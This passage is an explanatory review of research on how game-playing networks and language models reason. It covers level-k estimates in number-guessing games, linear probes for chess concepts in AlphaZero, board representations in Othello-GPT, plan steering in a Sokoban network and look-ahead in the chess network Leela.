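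They also used two other games. In the two-player Guessing Game, each player has a different range of numbers and a different multiplier, and tries to guess the other player's number times their own multiplier. In the 11–20 game, two players each receive the amount of money they ask for, between 11 and 20, plus a bonus of 20 if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, and a level-2 player asks for 18.

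The table gives Kader and Lee's estimates of τ. The third column is a variant of the first game with a multiplier of 4/3.

| Player | Two thirds of the average | Four thirds of the average | Guessing Game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
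| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models generally reason more deeply than standard models and often match or exceed people. The 11–20 game is a clear exception, where people mostly behaved like level-2 and level-3 players and only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking looked comparable when they fitted level-k theory.

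The estimates depend heavily on the theory. The estimate of zero for people in the first column would mean they guess at random, but level-k theory usually describes people in this game as a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. Some estimates are also very uncertain. For example, the 95 per cent interval for Claude 4's score of 4.00 runs from 0.00 to 4.23.

Reasoning at a higher level does not necessarily produce better play. If the average guess is 36, the winning number is 24, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would lose to someone who had judged the others correctly.

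All six models are now old. Kader and Lee expect the gap between reasoning models and standard ones to narrow, because newer standard models probably learn from the output of reasoning models.

### Have the models read about these games?

Economists have written about the two-thirds game for decades, so a language model might have memorised that sophisticated players pick low numbers. One test of this is Kader and Lee's variant with a multiplier of 4/3, where the reasoning is the same but the numbers go up, from 50 to 67 to 89 and then to the maximum of 100. Every model's score fell sharply, although all of them answered questions about the rules correctly. Kader and Lee suggest that the models were mostly trained on versions in which the numbers go down.

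The fall is weaker evidence of memorisation because people also found the variant hard. They scored only 0.36, and an earlier experiment with a multiplier of 1.3 produced an estimate of zero. It is unclear whether people beat o1-preview on the variant, since o1-preview has the higher τ but a direct comparison of the guesses favours people.

The Guessing Game is less well known, and remembering to guess low would not help, because the best direction changes with the multipliers. The reasoning models' scores there are some evidence that they calculated their guesses rather than recalled them. Standard models did much worse. Kader and Lee did not run the full game with GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5 Flash, because these models almost always failed to name the best reply to a given guess.

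This test is not conclusive. Kader and Lee used the same 16 sets of ranges and multipliers as a 2006 study, so the models' training text could have included the solutions. Drawing new ranges and multipliers at random would largely remove that possibility.

Another approach is to disguise the game. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) reworded the instructions to make models less likely to rely on published analyses. But it used a two-player version of the two-thirds game, in which the smaller number always wins, so a player can safely pick 0 without thinking about the opponent. The level-k formula would still classify that player as an extremely deep reasoner. This may help explain why o1-preview achieved its highest score, 7.09, in Kader and Lee's two-player version.

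Repeated play can mislead in a similar way. When Kader and Lee ran the two-thirds game for ten rounds and announced the target number after each, most models' guesses fell close to 0. But guesses would also fall to about 1.3 by the tenth round if every player started at 50 and then just copied the previous target.

### What a fixed list leaves out

A method that matches behaviour to a fixed list of strategies can find only the strategies on that list. A model that picked 22 for no strategic reason would still count towards level 2. In *Game Reasoning Arena*, Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev (2025) sorted language models' explanations of their moves into seven types by searching for particular words. In some games, a sizeable share of the explanations fitted none of the types. The word search can also produce false matches, because the word "strategy" counts as a sign of "rule-based" reasoning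 and the sample prompt tells the model to think through "the game strategy".

Even when a match is correct, the strategy may reflect the demands of the game rather than anything particular to the player. Google DeepMind (2018) reports that its program AlphaZero taught itself common human ideas in chess, such as king safety. But any strong player has to protect the king, because losing it loses the game. Similarly, two strong Go players who have never met may find the same joseki, a standard sequence of corner moves, because the other moves are worse.

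A match is more informative when several options are equally good and the machine consistently picks the one people prefer. For AlphaGo Zero, one could look for corner positions where a strong program rates several moves as equal but professionals nearly always play one of them. If AlphaGo Zero also favoured that move, the quality of the move would not explain the match.

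## Searching a network for human concepts

Two players can make the same move for different reasons, so matching a network's moves to named strategies does not show what the network computed before choosing them. Researchers therefore also look inside the network for concepts that people use, such as king safety in chess. Strategies often depend on such concepts, although the two are distinct. For example, giving up a pawn to expose the enemy king requires some estimate of how safe that king is.

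### How a linear probe works

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in the chess version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. One of the simpler concepts was whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

The researchers first took positions from 100,000 recorded games and used a program to label each position 1 if the queen could be captured and 0 if not. They kept equal numbers of positions with each label, so guessing would be right half the time.

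They then ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations of one layer, which are 16,384 numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

g(z) = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

the average of (g(z) − c)², plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

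where c is the label. The first part penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the use of many activations, so most weights end up at zero. The network's own weights do not change.

Finally, the researchers scored the probe on new positions. The score is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1, so 50 per cent correct gives 0 and 90 per cent gives 0.8. For concepts with a numerical value, the probe leaves out σ, and the score is

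r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, which limits what it can work out by itself. Whether a queen can be captured depends on where the queen is, where the attackers are and what stands between them, so no simple sum over the raw board gives the answer. The bishop pair (one bishop on light squares and one on dark) would be a poor test because a player with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour, so a probe could just count bishops.

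### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and probed the network without its search. The longer 2021 preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues lists 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose handwritten formula scores features such as material, mobility and threats. It also lists 116 concepts that the team programmed itself, such as forks, pins and isolated pawns.

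For each concept, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the network's 20 layers at many points in training. They plotted the scores by layer and training step in what they called a "what–when–where plot". Layer 0 (the raw board) and step 0 (the untrained network) serve as baselines. As a further check, they fitted probes to random labels, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

| Concept | Pattern in the plot |
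|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | Very low early in training; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps on |
| Opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Score keeps rising through the layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Peaks in an early layer of the trained network, then drops sharply |
| Value of one side's pieces | Easy to read everywhere, even from the raw board |
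| Number of pawns on the same colour as one's own bishop | Low even at its peak |

For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. A second training run, starting from different random weights, produced very similar plots, so the pattern was not an accident of one network.

The comparison with the raw board cannot always show whether the network has computed something new, because a score can also rise when the network gathers scattered information into fewer activations. For example, the difference in value between the two sides' pieces became readable only after training, although a linear probe with no penalty on its weights could compute it exactly from the raw board by subtracting one sum from another. This is less of a worry for concepts such as a checkmate threat, which no weighted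 sum of the pieces can express.

Probing can also find only the concepts that researchers have listed in advance. McGrath and colleagues tried to get around this by breaking each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the third layer seemed to represent the number of enemy pieces that could move to each square, but the team could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes how later researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that have no human name.

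### The early burst

The jump at about 32,000 steps came only 3 per cent of the way through training. To find out whether AlphaZero's judgement of positions changed at the same time, McGrath and colleagues reversed the method. Instead of predicting a concept from the network, they predicted the network's value estimate from a handful of concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The weights show how closely each concept goes with AlphaZero's estimate. When the concepts were just differences in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space had a detectable weight by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after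 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000.

Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He gave his assessment before seeing the other results.

| Versions compared (training steps) | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | The later version had a solid grasp of what pieces are worth |
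| 32,000 and 64,000 | The later version judged king safety better in unbalanced positions |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | The later version knew much better which attacks would succeed |

The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, but against the 64,000-step version it lost 79 of 100 and won one. Kramnik put material first and king safety later, which matches the weights. Because the two methods are so different, this match is decent evidence about the order, though it would be stronger if other grandmasters had independently named the same themes.

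Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the team ran 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by an estimated 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123 points. These gaps are small, and the team calls them circumstantial evidence.

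### Openings compared with human history

AlphaZero's openings changed during the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave roughly equal probability to every first move. Within about 30,000 more steps, it had adopted the two classic ones, which advance the king's or queen's pawn two squares. The total probability it gave to Black's four most popular replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 per cent to 80 per cent by about 60,000 steps.

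McGrath and colleagues compared this with five centuries of human games. They measured the variety of first moves using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. An entropy of H bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among 2ᴴ moves. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits, an even choice among all 20 first moves, to an average of 2.86, equivalent to about seven moves. Among human players it rose from 0.33 bits in games from 1400 to 1800, when nearly everyone moved the king's pawn, to 1.87 in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to between three and four moves.

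The contrast is real but hard to interpret. The human figures come from many fairly skilled players, and the database has only 135 games from before 1800. AlphaZero's figures come from one network at a time and include early training, when it had not yet learned to favour some moves over others. Random variation also kept some probability on every move, as in AlphaGo Zero's training.

A better test, as in Go, is a choice between equally good moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a centuries-old opening, many experts now rate two replies for Black as equal: the pawn move 3…a6 and the Berlin Defence, which was long considered slightly worse until Kramnik made it fashionable. Of four training runs, two gave the Berlin about 90 per cent of the probability and two gave 3…a6 nearly as much. Because the favoured move differed between runs, someone who studied only one could have concluded either that AlphaZero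 matched the traditional view that 3…a6 is slightly better or that it contradicted it.

### What a probe finds in an untrained network

A probe can partly succeed on an untrained network, as with the film reviews mentioned earlier, because random weights do not erase the information in the input. This matters when interpreting Othello-GPT, a small language model named after a board game. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs, and a new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its first choice of next move was legal 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent before training. Memorisation does not explain this, because a version that never saw games starting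 with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well on the full range of games.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations, classifying each square as black, white or empty. They used a linear probe and a more powerful one with two layers. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer of the network.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
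| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. The linear probe lowers this to 20.4 per cent, but most of that improvement also appears with the untrained network. The two-layer probe is itself a small neural network, so it might have worked out the board from the moves alone. Its 25.4 per cent error on the untrained network makes this unlikely, because a probe that could do so should have done much better there.

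Later work has strengthened the result. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### Labels that nearly fit

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple linear form, contrary to what Li and colleagues had concluded a year earlier. The earlier work had labelled discs as black or white, but the model records them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same black disc changes category every turn. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*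 (2023) reports that such a probe works even on a single-layer version of the model.

The original linear probe apparently detected whether a square was occupied but almost nothing about its colour. Its accuracy of 75 per cent could have been a clue. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and picked colours at random for the others would get about 76 per cent right. Freeborn argues that such mismatches between what networks learn and the natural variables of a subject are common.

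McGrath and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's overall score. In 12 positions, the probe was far too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for such captures, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The probe was therefore picking up an evaluation that resembled Stockfish's but also took such captures into account.

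A label can also fit because the examples share an irrelevant feature. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) checked for this with probes for six concepts in a chess-playing transformer. They fitted the probes using ordinary positions, then tested them on Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces in a random order. Accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for the knight outpost (a protected square where enemy pawns can't easily attack a knight) and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre.

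Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than on the concepts. The evidence for this is thin. The probes were trained only on ordinary positions, so they may have failed on Chess960 even if the network's concepts carried over. There were only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, and none of the four main comparisons used the raw board or an untrained network. Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent in deeper layers, which they describe as a drift towards "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues, who saw some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers, suggest more ordinary explanations: the network may use the information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

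A stricter control uses examples that are almost identical except for what matters. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to find a feature that was present after a strong move and absent after a weaker one. One answer was that Black had a pawn on a certain square, which was true but had little to do with who was winning. To expose such answers, they added positions in which the same strong move was followed by a mistake that lost the advantage. The feature was still there, so it could not explain the advantage. On a score that takes the worst result across three groups of new positions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent when simply asked for features and 29.6 per cent with a method that first collected features common in winning positions. The study did not use probes, but the control would suit them. For the queen-capture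 probe, one could add positions that differ only by a single pawn blocking the capture.

### Concepts that are present but unused

An accurate probe, even with the right label, doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. To address this, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of how a program plays in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells. Their nine concepts included the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

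As a baseline for the probes, the researchers scrambled the boards, rearranging the cells in the same way each time. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. Probes detected ladders, which are patterns that run along the edge of the board, with high accuracy, but they did nearly as well on scrambled boards. The high accuracy was therefore weak evidence that the network had a concept of ladders.

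To test the program's play, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per concept. On boards for helpful patterns such as the bridge, the program had to complete the pattern or lose. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win.

The search used concepts before the network represented them. Success in the tests began to improve earlier in training than the probes' accuracy did, and the program with its search improved before the network alone. The search apparently discovered the patterns, and the network then learned them in training. Someone who saw only the early games would have wrongly concluded that the network represented bridges.

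Dead cells are empty cells that cannot affect the result, whoever fills them, so playing there wastes a move. Probes could detect them, though less well than most other patterns, yet the fully trained program still made pointless moves in about 25 per cent of the tests on dead cells and a related pattern. This may not have been due to a failure to recognise them. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game did not reduce its reward.

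These tests do not show that the concept the probe found produced the winning move. As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, the program might have passed the bridge test by following a more general rule, such as blocking any chain that is about to win. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the chess network Leela uses a concept, by measuring which Stockfish concepts each layer's preferred moves would increase or decrease. This shows the moves' effects, but a move can improve king safety even if king safety played no part in how the network selected it.

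The most direct test is to change the concept inside the network. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that cannot occur in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

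However, Othello-GPT may not rely only on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model first updates its board and then works out the legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model probably combines the board with a shortcut.

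McGrath and colleagues did not attempt this kind of test on AlphaZero. They explain that it is harder in chess because changing one concept can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Altering the activations directly avoids having to find a suitable position, but it may put the network into a state that never occurs in real play. Researchers have since run such experiments on Leela and on networks that play Sokoban.

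## Changing a network's internal plan to see whether its moves change

If a network chooses its moves by planning, changing the plan should change the moves. Researchers can test this directly by editing a network's activations while it chooses a move, and they have done so with a network that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and with the chess network Leela. Both networks appear to do something like look-ahead, which means computing the consequences of future moves before choosing the present one. However, Leela sometimes finds a winning line and then plays a different move.

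### Patching and steering as experiments

Activation patching compares two nearly identical inputs. In chess, the "clean" input might be a position with one winning move, and the "corrupted" input the same position with a pawn missing, so that the move no longer wins. The researcher runs the network on both and saves the activations, then runs the clean position again, but overwrites the activations at one place in the network with those from the corrupted position and lets the later layers run as usual. If the probability of the winning move drops sharply, that place held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions. Repeating the test at many places shows where the important information is. A cruder version, called ablation, replaces activations with zeros.

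Steering needs no second input. It adds a chosen direction v to the activations h:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The direction often comes from a probe, because a probe's weights point towards the activations that go with a concept.

Both methods need controls, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere can change a network's output. The usual controls are patching at other places and steering by the same amount in random directions. A drop in one move's probability shows that the altered activations had some influence, but it is better evidence of planning if the network carries out a particular new plan from start to finish.

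### A Sokoban player with no search program

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Bush and colleagues used 8 × 8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move, in steps called ticks. The agent has no search program or explicit model of the game, and it learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

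Earlier work had found that agents of this type solve more puzzles when made to stand still for a few steps first, as though they were using the time to think. To tell planning from rules of thumb, Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

They looked for plans in the form of two concepts, which apply to each square separately:

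- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Both have five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so a linear probe that reads it from the activations is predicting the agent's behaviour. Probes that used only the 32 activations for one square did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares greatly helped the raw-board probes but made little difference to the activation probes. The network therefore seems to store each part of its plan at the square that part concerns.

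### Building a route from both ends

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, form something like a route map. Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop from tick to tick. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, until the two parts met. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

The maps also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, but pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, they led the box along a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows initially sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not others.

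This resembles a method that computer scientists call bidirectional search, which can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. In an idealised case where a route takes ten pushes and each can go in four directions, searching forwards means considering up to 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. Searching five pushes from each end means considering up to 2 × 4⁵, or 2,048. Bush and colleagues describe the network's method as parallelised because it updates every square at once, whereas standard search programs extend one route at a time.

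If the agent is searching, more time should let it search further. Bush and colleagues gave it 15 extra ticks by making it stand still for five steps, and the plan decoded with probes then predicted its later behaviour better. They also built levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do so when the corridor was 10 squares long, and three when it was 14.

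We would expect this from a search that spreads along the corridor, but it doesn't rule out other methods. The network passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, so any method that depends on the far end of a corridor would take longer when the corridor is longer.

### Imposing a different plan

For the main test, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for a move such as "down" at the first square of the long route. In the steering formula, h is the 32 numbers for a square, v is the 32 weights that the probe uses for the chosen value, and α is 1. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They tried to redirect the agent in 200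 puzzles and a box in another 200. As a control, they repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Random control | Box takes long route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely from one random direction to another. A likely reason is that a strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long one. The box results for the third layer are the most convincing because random directions almost never worked there.

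The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a probe detects a connected route along the long path a few steps later. Forcing one move would not have produced this route.

The researchers also compared versions of the network from the first 50 million moves of training. Versions with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time. This comparison is weaker evidence, since both measures could have risen just because the network was improving overall.

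### Finding the plan in the weights

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. At the start of a level, the network sometimes paced in cycles, which gave it more time to compute. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how that network builds its plan.

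The researchers didn't need probes to read the plan. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and many of the channels each stand for a single direction. If the "box right" channel has a high value at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. The researchers inspected every channel and classed 59 as path channels, which together hold the plan. Another 16 hold information such as the next action or the positions of targets, and 21 remain unexplained.

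To check these labels, the researchers erased the information that channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing it in the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

The plan develops through small grids of weights, called kernels, that calculate each square's new value from its own old value and its neighbours'. Taufeeque and colleagues describe four processes:

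1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets, and start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Others extend these pieces, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until the one with the stronger signal wins.

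The researchers tested the last process on a level with two equally good routes. When they deleted the weights between the competing channels, both routes stayed active. They also tested the second process: if the extension kernels maintain routes, strengthening them should allow longer ones. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied those weights by 1.4.

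Editing the box channels also made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3 per cent of cases, slightly more often than editing with probes (82.5 per cent). Editing the channels that represent the agent's own path worked in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 20.7 per cent for probes. The researchers explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

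### How close this is to bidirectional search

The route maps suggested that the network works from both ends, but Bush and colleagues illustrated this with levels they had designed to make plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often it happens. The weights are much better evidence, because the kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards are a permanent part of the network and operate on every board. Taufeeque and colleagues also found extension kernels and competition between routes in four more networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

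The rival explanations are also fairly weak here. The network had no search program to imitate and no text to copy. Any successful Sokoban solver must find routes from boxes to targets, but it doesn't have to build them from both ends.

Still, the network does not work exactly like a textbook search program, which tracks complete board positions and checks whether the two halves of the search have reached the same one. The network instead keeps a direction for each square, and routes can strengthen, weaken or suppress each other.

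Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent a route's length, although an observer would naturally say that the agent compares routes and prefers the shorter one, as its training rewarded it for doing. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner and so gains an early advantage. The researchers exploited this to get the agent to take the longer of two routes.

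### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that trains in the same way as AlphaZero and normally uses a tree search. To study look-ahead, researchers use its network without the search. The network chooses a move after a single pass through its layers. It is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads carry information between squares. For any board position, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each controlling how much information one square receives from another.

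The first detailed evidence came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4, giving checkmate. The researchers counted each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third.

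If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should influence its choice of the first. The researchers looked for this information on the square where the third move ends, which is h4 in the example. They created corrupted positions by making small changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. If a change had worked through a simple rule of thumb, it would probably have affected both networks. They then patched one square and one layer at a time.

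They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the third-move square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the square where the first move ends, had an average effect of only 0.55.

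Jenner and colleagues then looked for how this information reaches the first move, and one attention head, L12H12, stood out. They zeroed the single entry in its attention pattern that carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles, and generally had a far larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this head cannot be the whole mechanism.

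Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked information from leaving its destination square through the "rook heads". Blocking the heads that matched the piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests the network uses these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

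A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But the puzzles were unusually difficult and many involved sacrifices, so the study does not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. It also examined only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search would compare several.

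### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the first player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth-move square had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, a probe's accuracy was low but better than on a random network, so seven moves may be close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

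Cruz also chose 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, as one would expect if Leela compares the two. This result begins to fill the gap that Jenner and colleagues left.

The mechanism depends heavily on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move ended, usually to capture the piece there. It responds similarly whether this pattern occurs at the start of a line, or two or four moves later. In puzzles where all three moves end on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Another head, L12H17, is more active in longer puzzles that do not end in checkmate.

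Leela's reuse of the same mechanism at different depths is what we would expect from a general method of looking ahead, but a network that had learned to recognise common patterns of exchanges might do the same. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing Leela on chess with slightly different rules. Familiar patterns should be less useful there, while a general method might still work.

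### Tracing individual tactical ideas

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to find which tactical ideas go into look-ahead, since knowing where it happens does not explain this. They broke down the computations of BT4, a newer Leela network, into sparse features, each active on only some squares and in some positions.

The researchers named many features after chess ideas and tested some of the names with simple rules. Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the rule holds, and recall is the share of cases where the rule holds that activate the feature.

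| Name of feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| Square that the player's own bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square that an opposing rook defends along a row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Checkmate target for the player's own queen or rook | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple names fit much better than the tactical ones. The fourth name is also stronger than its test supports, because the rule only requires that the queen or rook could give check, which is far more common than checkmate. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall partly to the network splitting an idea across several narrower features.

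Three chess players also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature seemed to respond to the same thing. Features from the network's feed-forward parts, which process each square separately, averaged 4.15, and those from its attention heads 3.73. Individual neurons averaged 2.05, so the features are much easier to interpret than the neurons.

Lin and colleagues then linked the features that most affected a chosen move into what they call a reasoning pathway. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. They changed several features to find out why:

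- The checkmate works because a bishop on d3 also controls h7. Cutting the links that carry this information lowered the move's probability to 23.4 per cent.
- Making the network treat h7 as though an opposing rook defended it lowered the probability to 9.3 per cent.
- Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6 per cent, about the same as taking the pawn off the board.

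The first two results make good chess sense. The third is puzzling because the g2 pawn has no part in the checkmate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network is too cautious because it gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with the pawn. But when they altered one of the features they thought linked the pawn to the queen move, the move's probability rose by less than four percentage points, which leaves most of the pawn's effect unexplained.

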